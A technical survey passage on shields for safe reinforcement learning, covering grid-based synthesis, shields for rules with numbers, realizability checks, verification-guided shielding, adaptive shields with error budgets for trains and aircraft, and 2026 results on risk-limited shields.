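Finer cells make the verdicts more precise, but the number of cells grows much faster than the precision. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) derives a bound on how far the probability of safety on the grid can differ from the true probability. The bound shrinks in proportion to the cell width, so halving the bound for a system with six variables takes 64 times as many cells. A designer can instead keep the larger cells and require a higher probability of safety on the grid to compensate for the error.

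Large cells make a shield too strict because each verdict has to hold for every state in the cell. Suppose the speed cells are 5 metres per second wide for the train that brakes at 2 metres per second squared and makes a decision once a second. If the train brakes from 24 metres per second, it slows to 22 after a second, which is still in the cell from 20 to 25. The grid doesn't record where in the cell the train is, so the calculation has to allow for a speed of 24 again, and again a second after that. On the grid, the train might never slow down, so the shield treats the whole cell as unsafe, however much track lies ahead.

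Speed cells 1 metre per second wide, with a separate cell for a stationary train, solve this problem, because each second of braking then moves the train down two cells. What remains is the error from the distance cells. For a train travelling at between 20 and 21 metres per second, the results are:

| Length of each distance cell | Cells for 10 km of track and speeds up to 50 m/s | Track the shield requires for stopping |
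|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 51,000 | 160 m |
| 1 m | 510,000 | 111 m |
| No cells (exact formula) | none | 100 to 110.25 m |

A train at 20 metres per second with 150 metres left could easily stop, but the grid with 10-metre cells classifies its state as unsafe. The calculation rounds the distance down after every second of braking, and these rounding errors add up.

### Finding a cell's successors by simulation

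To solve the safety game on a grid, a program must find which cells each action can lead to. It can't try every state in a cell because there are infinitely many. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) estimates the reachable cells by simulation. The program places n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, or n² points for two variables. It simulates one control period from each point and records every cell in which a simulation ends. If the outcome also depends on a random value, the program samples that value's range in the same way or uses the worst value. It then solves the game by elimination, as in 2017.

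In the main example, a player must keep a bouncing ball from ever coming to rest. The player may hit the ball every 0.1 seconds, but a hit only works when the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. Each bounce takes away between 3% and 15% of the ball's speed. The grid has two dimensions, height and velocity.

Simulation can miss a transition to a dangerous state because the program tests only 16 states in each cell, with four points per dimension. The shield may then allow an unsafe action even though the model is accurate, so there is no proof that the shield is safe. Brorholt and colleagues instead tested the shield with an agent that chose actions at random from those it allowed, for a million episodes. A million episodes without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that the risk per episode is at most about 5 in a million.

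They also built shields with JuliaReach, a program that computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible successor:

| Cells | How the program found successors | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | Simulation, 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | violation in the test |
| 0.9 million | Simulation, 4 points | 2 min 14 s | no violations |
| 3.6 million | Simulation, 4 points | 19 min | no violations |
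| 3.6 million | Simulation, 16 points | 57 min | no violations |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step of 0.002 | 24.5 hours | starting state excluded |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step of 0.001 | 41 hours | proved safe |

On the same grid, the JuliaReach proof took about 130 times as long as simulation with four points. JuliaReach also needed the finer grid, because on the coarser one it could not show that a safe strategy existed. The two methods produced very similar shields, but the proved one was slightly stricter.

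Cells that were too large also caused problems in other systems. In a cruise control system with 190,000 cells, the shield excluded the state in which the car starts. Halving the cell width raised the number of cells to 1.5 million, and the shield then worked. In a voltage converter with 310,000 cells, simulating two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the test. With three or four points, the simulation found more transitions, and no safe strategy existed from the starting state. The two-point shield may therefore have existed only because the simulation had missed those transitions. With 1.7 million cells, the program found a shield with two, three or four points.

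The experiments also support using a shield during training. In cruise control, an agent that trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for an agent that received the shield only after training. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the second agent may have learned an unsafe strategy, which the shield then keeps interrupting.

### Changing the shape and number of cells

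Rectangular cells suit some systems badly. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with a round obstacle in the centre. Every point that starts outside the obstacle stays outside it. On a coarse grid of squares, however, the calculation marks the squares that touch the obstacle as unsafe, then repeatedly marks every square containing a state that moves into a marked one, until no safe square is left.

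The problem disappears if the grid uses the distance from the centre and the angle instead of horizontal and vertical position. The distance never changes, so a point in an outer ring stays in that ring, and only the rings that touch the obstacle are unsafe. In three case studies, such changes of coordinates improved on the standard method by several orders of magnitude. However, somebody has to find suitable coordinates. The researchers used their knowledge of the system in two of the studies and a heuristic method in the third.

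Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, turned the simulation method into a tool that allows a different cell width for each variable. To reduce the memory the finished shield needs, the tool merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree, a series of comparisons such as "is the speed below 12?". Merging doesn't change the verdicts, but it starts from the complete grid, so the tool still has to compute a verdict for every small cell first.

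The tool trades some reliability for convenience. It samples random events from their probability distribution instead of covering the range evenly, so it can miss rare outcomes, although the user can have it repeat the sampling. The user must also decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the bouncing-ball shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Counting it as safe makes the shield more permissive, but behavior outside the grid is then unchecked.

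Methods published in 2026 still need a finite version of a continuous system. Hashimoto and colleagues look up each state on a lattice of points. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proves its guarantees only for finite models and leaves converting a continuous system into a finite model to a separate method. Its taxiway test uses the same 15 states as the 2025 test by Scarbro and colleagues, plus a failure state.

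### Rules about numbers

In linear temporal logic modulo theories, rules can contain numbers, so the designer no longer has to turn them into true-or-false signals by hand. A "theory" here is a formal system for one kind of data, such as arithmetic on whole numbers. In 2019, Wu and colleagues built shields for rules in linear arithmetic on real numbers. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method that also handles whole numbers and nonlinear arithmetic.

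Their example has two rules. At each step, the environment supplies a whole number x and the controller answers with a whole number y:

1. If x is less than 10, the next y must be greater than 9.
2. If x is 10 or more, y must not be greater than x.

The rules contain three numerical conditions: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The program replaces each with a true-or-false variable. It also has to record which combinations are possible, because arithmetic connects the conditions. This sorts the infinitely many inputs into three groups:

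| Input | How many of "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" can be true |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 10 | one or both |
| x = 9 | exactly one |
| x ≤ 8 | one or neither |

After this step, called Boolean abstraction, the program solves an ordinary finite game.

During operation, the shield determines which group x belongs to and which conditions the controller's answer satisfies. If the solution of the game allows that combination, the shield leaves the answer unchanged. Otherwise, it picks an allowed combination and a solver finds a number that fits it. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the controller's answer to the second input is 11. Rule 1 requires an answer above 9 and rule 2 requires an answer of at most 10, so the solver returns 10. If the second input were 15, any answer from 10 to 15 would satisfy both rules. The designer can ask for the one closest to the controller's answer, so 18 would become 15.

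A shield of this kind can still block safe answers. To shorten the computation done in advance, the program may drop the group x ≤ 8 and treat its inputs like x = 9, which leaves the controller fewer options. For example, the answer 2 breaks no rule when x is 0 and the previous input was at least 10. The shield still replaces it, because no answer makes both conditions false when x = 9. Keeping all the groups and every winning move avoids these unnecessary corrections but takes longer to compute.

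Rodríguez and colleagues measured the time per decision on 13 sets of rules from the 2019 work. Their solver averaged 0.157 milliseconds per answer, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the older method. Asking for the closest answer raised the average to about 0.17 milliseconds. They don't report how long the slowest decisions took.

### Making sure that an answer exists

Some rules leave the solver with no valid answer for certain inputs. Suppose y must be greater than x but no greater than 10. If x is 3, y can be 4, but if x is 10, no value of y works. Rules are realizable if the controller can always find a valid answer, whatever inputs arrive. The winning region of a finite game has this property, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their robust shields do too.

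*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) shows how to check realizability for robots with continuous sensor readings and movements. Before the robot operates, a program determines whether a safe action exists for every possible combination of sensor readings and shield memory.

No algorithm can answer this question for every rule that compares a value with an earlier one. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that movement is predictable. If a robot at position x takes a step a, the rule can refer to its next position as x + a, without looking back at earlier values. This doesn't work if wind or slippery ground makes the next position uncertain.

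In the main test, a simulated robot crosses an unknown area using 23 distance sensors. One rule forbids turning right if any reading is below that sensor's threshold. With only such collision rules, the robot sometimes moved back and forth until it ran out of time. The researchers therefore added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a given number of steps. Two actions or places count as the same if they fall in the same cell.

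The new rule can use up the robot's options. The table shows in how many of 500 episodes the shield had no action left:

| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 remembered steps and 30 action cells, the robot never got stuck in 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that it could. Testing alone would probably have missed this, since 500 successful episodes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. However, the check covers every possible state, including ones the shielded robot would never reach, so it can reject rules that would work in practice.

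A realizable rule can still fail to enforce the intended safety property. In an introductory example, Kim and colleagues want to keep an agent's position x on a line from falling below zero. Their rule requires the agent's step a to be at least −1 whenever x is less than 1. An agent at 0.5 can obey this rule, take a step of −1 and end up at −0.5. The correct condition is x + a ≥ 0.

In the robot tests, four trained controllers collided in 1% to 4% of runs without a shield and in none with it. A fifth controller, which received no distance readings, collided in 78% of runs without a shield. The shield's full set of rules reduced this to about 1%. Gaps between the shield's sensors caused the remaining collisions. This controller reached its goal in 47% of runs when the solver replaced unsafe actions with any safe action, and in 69% when the solver chose the safe action whose turning speed was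 closest to the original.

Kim and colleagues give no solver times and list the time needed to find a safe action as an open problem. Their program limits the time spent searching for the closest action. If that time runs out, it searches for any safe action, with no time limit. A later paper, *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), addresses how to find out why a set of rules has no shield.

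### Running the shield only where the network needs it

Checking every decision becomes noticeably slow when a shield has many rules. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 formulas to protect small neural networks that steered an agent around obstacles in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional environment. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but calling it at every step made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long as running the network alone.

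Leaving the shield out was not an option. The five best networks had no collisions in 100 trial runs, yet a verification program found inputs for which each of them would hit something. Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to find out where a network can do without its shield:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates in which of them the network always acts safely.
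2. Marabou, a verification program for neural networks, checks each apparently safe region. It either proves that the network obeys the rules for every input there or finds a counterexample, in which case the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. Some safe inputs end up in them, which costs time but not safety.
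4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

They tested the method on five networks in Particle World and five in a robot navigation task:

| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Slowdown with verification | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of decisions that used the shield | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

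The method saved between 41% and 65% of the computing time in Particle World and between 21% and 71% in the navigation task. The researchers skipped the second step in the navigation task to save time, so the figures there come with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. One navigation network used the shield for only 1.3% of its decisions and still took 1.6 times as long as without it, which suggests that checking the input against the list of regions also takes time. Corsi and colleagues report slowdowns relative to a very small network rather than times in milliseconds, so their results don't show whether a robot could meet its deadlines.

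Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours for each Particle World network, which had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. In the worst case, the difficulty grows exponentially with network size, so the method may not be practical for large networks.

An ordinary shield works with any controller, but these proofs apply to only one network. Suppose Marabou has proved that a network never steers left in a region where an obstacle is close on the left, so the shield is switched off there. After retraining changes the network's weights, it may steer left for some input in that region, and nothing would stop the collision. Even a small update therefore requires a new check. During training the network changes constantly, so the shield would have to stay on throughout or the verification would have to run again after every update. Corsi and colleagues plan to extend the method to training. Changing the safety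 rules, for example because the robot now takes longer steps, also invalidates the list of safe regions, even if the network stays the same.

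## 2025: Proofs whose parameters are filled in during operation

The 2018 train formula needs a braking rate to be set before the train leaves, and a pessimistic value makes the train brake too early for the whole journey. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 list of candidate models helps only if one of the models uses the true rate.

Feng and colleagues replace the list with bounds. Their model contains unknown quantities, and the controller's formula refers only to upper and lower bounds on them. An expert proves in advance that the system is safe whenever the true values lie within the bounds. During operation, the shield measures how the system behaves, tightens the bounds and inserts them into the formula, without needing a new proof.

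### A train with uncertain brakes

In one of their examples, the train's actual acceleration a differs from the commanded acceleration u:

a = θu + φ

The number θ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant push, for example from a steady slope. The shield knows neither, only bounds on both. When the train brakes as hard as it can, at a commanded rate B, the worst case combines the weakest response with the strongest push. The train therefore slows down at a rate of at least

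b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

and needs at most v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. The invariant requires that b is positive and that this much track remains. Before the train accelerates, the shield also has to allow for the strongest possible response, so it uses an upper bound on θ as well.

The following numbers are illustrative. The train travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at a commanded 2 metres per second squared and makes a decision once a second:

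| | Early bounds | Later bounds | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1 |
| φ | at most 0.2 | at most 0.05 | 0 |
| Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Distance to stop | 142.9 m | 108.1 m | 100 m |
| Distance required before accelerating at a commanded 1 m/s² | 184.3 m | 140.9 m | 130.75 m |

The better estimates shorten the guaranteed stopping distance by about 35 metres. Even with perfect knowledge, the shield could save only another 8.

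### Why new information may only relax the shield

A state that the shield has accepted must remain safe when a bound is tightened, because the train may already be in that state. Feng and colleagues therefore require a proof that tightening any bound leaves the invariant true wherever it was true before. The train's invariant meets this condition because raising the lower bound on θ or reducing the upper bound on φ can only increase the guaranteed braking rate.

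A shield that used the middle of each range would fail the test. Suppose θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and φ is zero. The middle value, 1, gives a stopping distance of 100 metres, so the shield would accept a train with 110 metres left. If new measurements then narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 0.9, the middle value would be 0.85 and the stopping distance 117.6 metres, so it would be too late to stop the train.

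The rest of the proof follows the same steps as the proof for the 2018 train but treats the bounds as symbols, so it covers all the values the shield may insert later.

### Unknown functions

In another example, the unknown varies with position. The track's changing slope adds f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x. Knowing f at one point doesn't limit its value at the next unless there is a bound on how fast f can change, so the designer supplies a constant k and assumes that f changes by at most k per metre (f is "k-Lipschitz"). If f is at most 0.1 at the train's position, it is at most 0.1 + 50k anywhere within 50 metres.

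One of the simulated trains travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The value of k is 0.002, and f never exceeds 2.5 anywhere on the track. Suppose the shield has established that f is at most 0.1 at the train's current position. It calculates the stopping distance in two steps:

1. Using only the bound for the whole track, the train slows down by at least 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 metres per second squared and stops within 300 metres.
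2. Over those 300 metres, f can rise to at most 0.1 + 0.002 × 300 = 0.7. The train therefore slows down by at least 3.3 metres per second squared and stops within 136 metres.

Repeating the second step with 136 metres instead of 300 would reduce the distance to 124 metres. The published invariant includes the step only once, so a designer who wanted the further 12-metre reduction would have to write and prove a new invariant.

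The bound of 0.1 holds only at the point for which the shield computed it. As the train moves, the shield raises the bound by k per metre, or 0.06 per second at this speed. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the stopping distance remains valid as the bound rises. For each metre the train travels while braking, the bound rises by k, but the distance from step 1 shrinks by at least a metre. The calculated maximum slope that the train might still encounter therefore doesn't increase.

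### Combining noisy measurements

The sensors that measure the slope's effect are also imprecise. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the shield can average n measurements and use the bound

f(x) ≤ average of (ωᵢ + k × distance to xᵢ) + σz/√n

Here ωᵢ is the measurement taken at position xᵢ, and z depends on the shield's allowed error probability. For a probability of one in 100 million, z is about 5.6. The formula weights all measurements equally, but the shield may also use unequal weights.

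Averaging more measurements reduces the noise term but includes places farther away, where the slope may be different. Feng and colleagues tested two settings in which opposite choices work best:

- On uneven track with a precise sensor, k is 0.002 and σ is 0.001. A single measurement at the train's position needs a margin of only 0.006 for noise. A measurement from one second earlier, 30 metres back, adds 0.06 for the distance, so old data are of little use.
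- On smooth track with a noisy sensor, k is 0.00001 and σ is 1. A single measurement needs a margin of 5.6, which is useless because the shield already knows that f is at most 2.5. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to 1.1, and the distance adds less than 0.01.

To estimate θ for the first train, where both θ and φ are unknown, the shield compares pairs of measurements. If the measured acceleration is 1.02 at a command of 1 and −1.95 at a command of −2, the estimate for θ is 2.97/3 = 0.99. Noise affects the estimate less when the two commands are farther apart. To bound φ, the shield uses measurements taken while the train brakes or coasts. Coasting is the simplest case because the train's acceleration is then φ.

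### Spending an error budget

Each bound the shield computes from measurements has a small chance of being wrong, and the shield subtracts that chance from a budget of error probability fixed at the start. Feng and colleagues prove that if the model is accurate, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial budget, no matter how long the system runs. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving but remain valid.

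A fixed limit on the total chance of error also avoids the problem with repeatedly updated interval MDPs, where the chances of error add up. With normally distributed noise, the margin grows slowly as the limit gets stricter. Reducing the accepted chance of error from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million increases the margin from 3.1 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The inference policy, as Feng and colleagues call it, determines when to update, how much budget to spend and how to weight the measurements. The agent can learn this policy along with how to drive. The policy affects only how tight the bounds become, so a bad one makes the shield stricter than necessary but not less safe.

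Two restrictions prevent the agent from selecting favourable data. First, it is allowed to know where it took measurements but not their values. If each measurement gave a bound with a 1% chance of error, an agent that took ten measurements and kept the lowest bound would raise that chance to almost 10%. Second, the shield uses each measurement in only one control cycle, because a measurement influences what the train does next, and the train's later positions therefore contain information about the noise. The shield can keep using bounds it has already established without adding to the chance of error.

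### The four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested their shields in simulation:

- In "Sisyphean Train", a train has to climb the same hill again and again and stop within the last 100 metres before a station. The sensor noise is uniform instead of normal.
- In "Versatile Train", the track changes in every episode, and the agent also learns the inference policy.
- In "Crossing the River", a robot has to find a bridge at night with a lamp that reveals the bridge only from within 5 metres. The unknown quantity is the bridge's position, which appears in the safety rule instead of the physics.
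- In "Revisiting ACAS X", an aircraft has to avoid an intruder. The other plane may follow the rules of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, or it may do anything within its physical limits.

The error budget was one in 1,000 for the whole of training in "Sisyphean Train" and one in 10 million per episode in the others. The fixed shield kept its initial bounds, although its agent could see the improved estimates. The table gives averages over three training runs, with returns (total reward per episode) measured after training:

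| Case study | Return: no shield | Return: fixed shield | Return: adaptive shield | Crashes without a shield, training / testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 / 1.3 |
| Versatile Train, uneven track, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 / 0 |
| Versatile Train, smooth track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 / 0.7 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 / 0.7 |
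| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 / 25.0 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. In the train and aircraft tests, the adaptive shield recovered between 54% and 95% of the reward lost under the fixed shield. The size of that loss depended on the initial bounds, and Feng and colleagues describe the initial bound on the slope in "Sisyphean Train" as very conservative. A designer with better information at the start would gain less from adaptation.

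The adaptive shield helped most in the river test. With a fixed shield, the robot could never be certain enough of the bridge's position to cross, so it received a penalty of 0.1 at each of the 50 steps. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The paper says that a robot without a shield frequently falls into the river even after training, but its table lists an average of only 0.7 crashes in 10,000 test steps.

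In the aircraft test, the shield uses two independent checks, a radio call and an analysis of the other plane's path, to judge whether that plane follows the rules. Each check wrongly clears one in 10,000 planes that don't, which exceeds the budget of one in 10 million. Both are wrong together in one in 100 million such encounters, so the shield permits a gentler manoeuvre only if both checks are positive. Each check also misses 10% of the planes that do follow the rules, so the shield can recognise at most 81% of them.

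In "Versatile Train", Feng and colleagues compared the learned inference policy with two fixed schedules:

| Setting | Update every step | Update every 20 steps | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven track, precise sensor | 9.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Smooth track, noisy sensor | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

The paper says that the learned policy matches the best schedule in both settings. On uneven track, though, it did slightly worse than updating at every step. It was still the only one of the three to do well in both settings.

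The statistical method matters as much as the schedule. For uniform noise, Feng and colleagues tried two general inequalities, Hoeffding's and the older Chebyshev's. In "Sisyphean Train", the noise is at most 0.3 metres per second squared in either direction, and the shield averages 20 measurements at a time. An early update, 20 steps after the previous one, is allowed an error probability of 2.5 in 10 million. The margin of error is then 0.37 with Hoeffding's inequality and 77 with Chebyshev's. The shield started with a bound of 3 on what the slope adds, so the Chebyshev updates could not tighten it, and that version's return of 5.4 was no better than the fixed shield's.

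### What the absence of crashes establishes

A few thousand episodes without a crash can't confirm a failure rate of one in 10 million. The proof has to support that claim, and the experiments mainly check the software for gross errors. Tests with much larger budgets are more informative. On smooth track with a noisy sensor and a budget of 10% per episode, the shielded train crashed 124 times on average during training, while the guarantee would have permitted at least 400 crashes. With a budget of one in 1,000, it crashed 0.3 times on average, and with one in 100,000, it never crashed.

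In "Sisyphean Train", there were no crashes even with a budget of 100%, at which the theorem guarantees nothing, so the calculated bounds are probably much looser there than the stated error suggests. In the aircraft test, stricter budgets lowered the return from 10.1 with a budget of 10% per episode to 6.6 with one in 10 million and 6.0 with one in a billion. No setting in that test produced a crash.

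### Testing the claim about trade-offs

Feng and colleagues present their method as avoiding the trade-offs they see in earlier shields. There is good evidence that the shields add little runtime. In unoptimised Python, they took between 0.4 and 2.4 milliseconds per step, or 2.5% to 14.3% of training time. Almost all of this went into estimating the bounds, and evaluating the formula took at most about a quarter of a millisecond. These are averages, and the paper doesn't report the slowest steps. However, the work grows only in proportion to the number of measurements and the length of the specification, so a designer can limit it by having the shield combine fewer measurements.

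Like the 2018 method, the 2025 method needs no grid and works over an unlimited horizon. It also accepts unknown numbers and functions. Feng and colleagues believe that no earlier approach could handle the train on a varying slope or the aircraft with an intruder of unknown type. They acknowledge that reachability analysis with bounded disturbances could handle the train with unknown θ and φ. The four case studies do not include that train, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

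This shield uses probabilities only for measurements. Its physical model still has none, so rare brake faults make the shield as cautious as the earlier proof-based ones.

The shield can tighten its bounds on a constant such as θ but never loosen them. If rain reduces the train's real braking rate from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the train needs 133 metres to stop, but a shield with the later bounds in the table still allows only 108. Unlike the 2018 method, the published algorithm doesn't check whether new measurements contradict the model. A designer who expects such changes can describe the unknown as a function of time with a limited rate of change, as the aircraft model does for the intruder's speed. The shield then has to keep measuring, because old measurements gradually become less informative.

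Precision depends on the invariant, as the 12 metres in the slope calculation show. The paper measures precision only indirectly, through the agent's reward, and doesn't count how many safe actions the shield blocks.

The experiments leave out model-checking shields, reachability analysis and the list of candidate models. The fixed shield follows Fulton and Platzer's 2018 design. All four systems are simulations with only a few variables, so they don't show how the effort would grow for a robot arm with a dozen joints.

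### The work left to the expert

To use the method, an expert has to write the physical model, the controller, the invariant and the rules for turning measurements into bounds, and choose a fallback action such as full braking. The aircraft specification contains nine bounds and 15 rules for updating them. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where two of the four researchers work, is therefore being generous when it advertises the method as needing "minimal amounts of expert knowledge".

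The software turns a specification into a list of statements to prove. The case studies produced 32 of these, and a theorem prover settled 27 automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. This estimate doesn't include finding the invariant or building the model, which may take much longer. None of the statements involves probability, which spares the expert a difficult task. The software handles the statistics itself and enforces the rules against reusing or selecting data.

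A proof cannot check its assumptions about the real world. A sudden change of gradient would violate the assumed value of k. The noise must also be independent from one measurement to the next. If a sensor always reads 0.2 too low, averaging a hundred readings leaves the error at 0.2, and the shield will compute a tight bound that is wrong.

Feng and colleagues similarly criticize Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that many other adaptive shields use to estimate unknown functions. They argue that its guarantees rest on assumptions that are almost impossible to test. A limit on how fast a slope changes is easier to check, for example against the plans of a railway line, but someone still has to supply the correct value.

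### Other ways to adapt

Several other projects from 2025 and 2026 let a shield adapt without an expert's proof for each system. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, start from an approximate model and make the shield more conservative where the real system departs from it. They tested the method on a real robot, a Turtlebot 2, and report that it learned safely with minimal human intervention. The shield of Feng and colleagues, by contrast, can't become more conservative. To find the states from which a system can avoid danger, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves a differential equation, usually on a grid, so it scales badly as the number of variables grows.

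A learned model can replace the hand-written one, but the guarantee is weaker. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a learned model to predict the next state and allows for the model's errors statistically. If the shield finds no safe action, it samples several actions and picks the one predicted to stay farthest from danger. The theorem limits the average rate of violations, so a particular run can still crash. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar et al., 2026) uses a linear model and looks several steps ahead to allow for model errors and delays. It reports significantly fewer violations than existing methods, which is a weaker claim than a proof of safety.

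*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specification* (2025) describes a method for adapting a shield when the safety rule changes but the physics stays the same. It requires a few minutes of computation in advance. Adapting the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, while computing a new one from scratch took up to five times as long. The shields of Feng and colleagues took milliseconds, but an expert had done the corresponding advance work by hand.

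The two traditions could also be combined. Heck and colleagues write that shields which revise their model from data can be used with their own probabilistic shields if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. The error budget provides such a guarantee, though for continuous models instead of MDPs. Feng and colleagues suggest adding model checking and reachability analysis to their framework, so that a computer could produce some of the proofs that an expert now has to write.

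## 2026: What a shield can guarantee when some risk is allowed

The classical shield from 2017 is guaranteed to keep every controller safe and never to interfere with a controller that is already safe. Shields based on the probability of harm gave up both guarantees. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can always offer both once the designer accepts some risk. They also built shields that keep the total risk of a run below a stated limit.

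### How acceptable risks add up

One of the paper's examples, recast here with a drone, shows why the older rules fail. The drone has to land, which carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. On the way it passes two shortcuts, one after the other. Each shortcut it takes carries another 10% risk of a crash, and skipping one adds no risk.

| Shortcuts taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
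| One | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

With a limit of 20%, the drone may take either shortcut but not both. The relative rule from the Pac-Man shield can't enforce this. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action at most twice as risky as the safest one. At the first shortcut, the lowest risk is 10%. Taking the shortcut and then flying as safely as possible has a risk of 19%, so the shield allows it. If the drone survives, the risks at the second shortcut are again 10% and 19%, so the shield allows that too. The total risk of taking both shortcuts is 27.1%.

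No value of δ lets the drone take exactly one shortcut, because the rule allows both until δ exceeds about 0.53 and then blocks both. An additive margin and a fixed limit have the same defect, because they also ignore the risks the drone has already taken. With ten shortcuts instead of two, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow all of them, and the total risk would be 69%.

A single decision under the relative rule can exceed the limit. If the limit and the lowest available risk are both 10%, a rule with δ = 0.5 accepts an action with a risk of 15%. The rule can also block actions unnecessarily. If one action has no risk and the other has a risk of 10%, no controller can exceed a limit of 10%, but the rule blocks the second action.

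To enforce the 20% limit correctly, a shield must track whether the drone took the first shortcut. Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield as a function of the whole history and the controller's current choice. This choice may be random, such as "left with probability 0.3", and the shield checks these probabilities, not the action the controller then draws.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

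Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if the shielded system stays within the risk limit no matter which controller it supervises. A shield is maximally permissive if it never changes a controller's choices when that controller would stay within the limit without the shield.

Their proof that the two can conflict uses a system with only five states. Suppose a gust blows the drone left or right, each with probability one half. On either side, the drone can choose a harmless action or a harmful one that is certain to cause a crash. The limit is 50%. Three controllers matter here:

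- Controller L chooses the harmful action only on the left. It crashes half the time, which is within the limit.
- Controller R chooses the harmful action only on the right. It also stays within the limit.
- Controller B chooses the harmful action on both sides, so it always crashes.

A maximally permissive shield must leave both L and R alone, so it has to allow L's harmful action on the left and R's on the right. Suppose it supervises B. If the gust blows the drone left, the shield observes exactly what it would observe with L, so it allows the harmful action. If the gust blows the drone right, it observes what it would observe with R and allows the harmful action there too. The drone always crashes, so the shield isn't safe.

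Either harmful action is acceptable on its own, but not in combination with the other. To tell B from L, the shield would need information about what the controller would have done on the other side, and each run includes only one side.

The same conflict arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the designer can put another random event before the gust. With a limit of 10%, for example, this event could crash the drone in 5% of runs, lead to the gust in 10%, and end the run safely in the rest. The total risk then stays within 10% only if the drone crashes in at most half the runs that reach the gust.

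With a risk limit of zero, a harmful action on either side exceeds the limit by itself, so the shield can block it without information about the other side. This is why the classical shield can offer both guarantees. With a limit of 1, every controller is acceptable, so the shield never needs to intervene.

### Best-case and worst-case assumptions

A shield can still have one of the guarantees. The "optimistic" shield assumes that the controller takes the safest possible actions in every branch that the current run doesn't enter. It starts with an allowance equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk, and charges each choice an amount equal to

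(probability of getting this far) × (lowest risk after the choice − lowest risk before it)

In the shortcut example, the allowance is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. Taking the first shortcut adds 19 − 10 = 9 points of risk, so the shield permits it. The drone reaches the second shortcut with probability 0.9, so taking that one too would add another 8.1 points. The total would be 17.1 points, which exceeds the allowance, so the shield blocks the second shortcut. It would permit the second shortcut if the drone had skipped the first.

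The optimistic shield thus adds up risks correctly along one path, but fails when the risks lie in different branches. In the example with the gust, the allowance is 50 points, and the harmful action uses 0.5 × 100 = 50 points on either side. The shield therefore permits it on both sides, and the drone always crashes. The optimistic shield never changes the choices of a controller that is within the limit, but it can let other controllers exceed the limit.

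The "pessimistic" shield assumes the controller will take the most dangerous action at every other decision point. It permits a risky choice only if the controller's earlier choices were safe enough to keep the total risk within the limit under that assumption. It blocks the first shortcut because the drone might later take the second as well, which would bring the risk to 27.1%. If the drone skips the first, the worst possible total is 19%, so the shield permits the second. In the gust example, it blocks the harmful action on both sides. This shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it often blocks choices that would have been acceptable.

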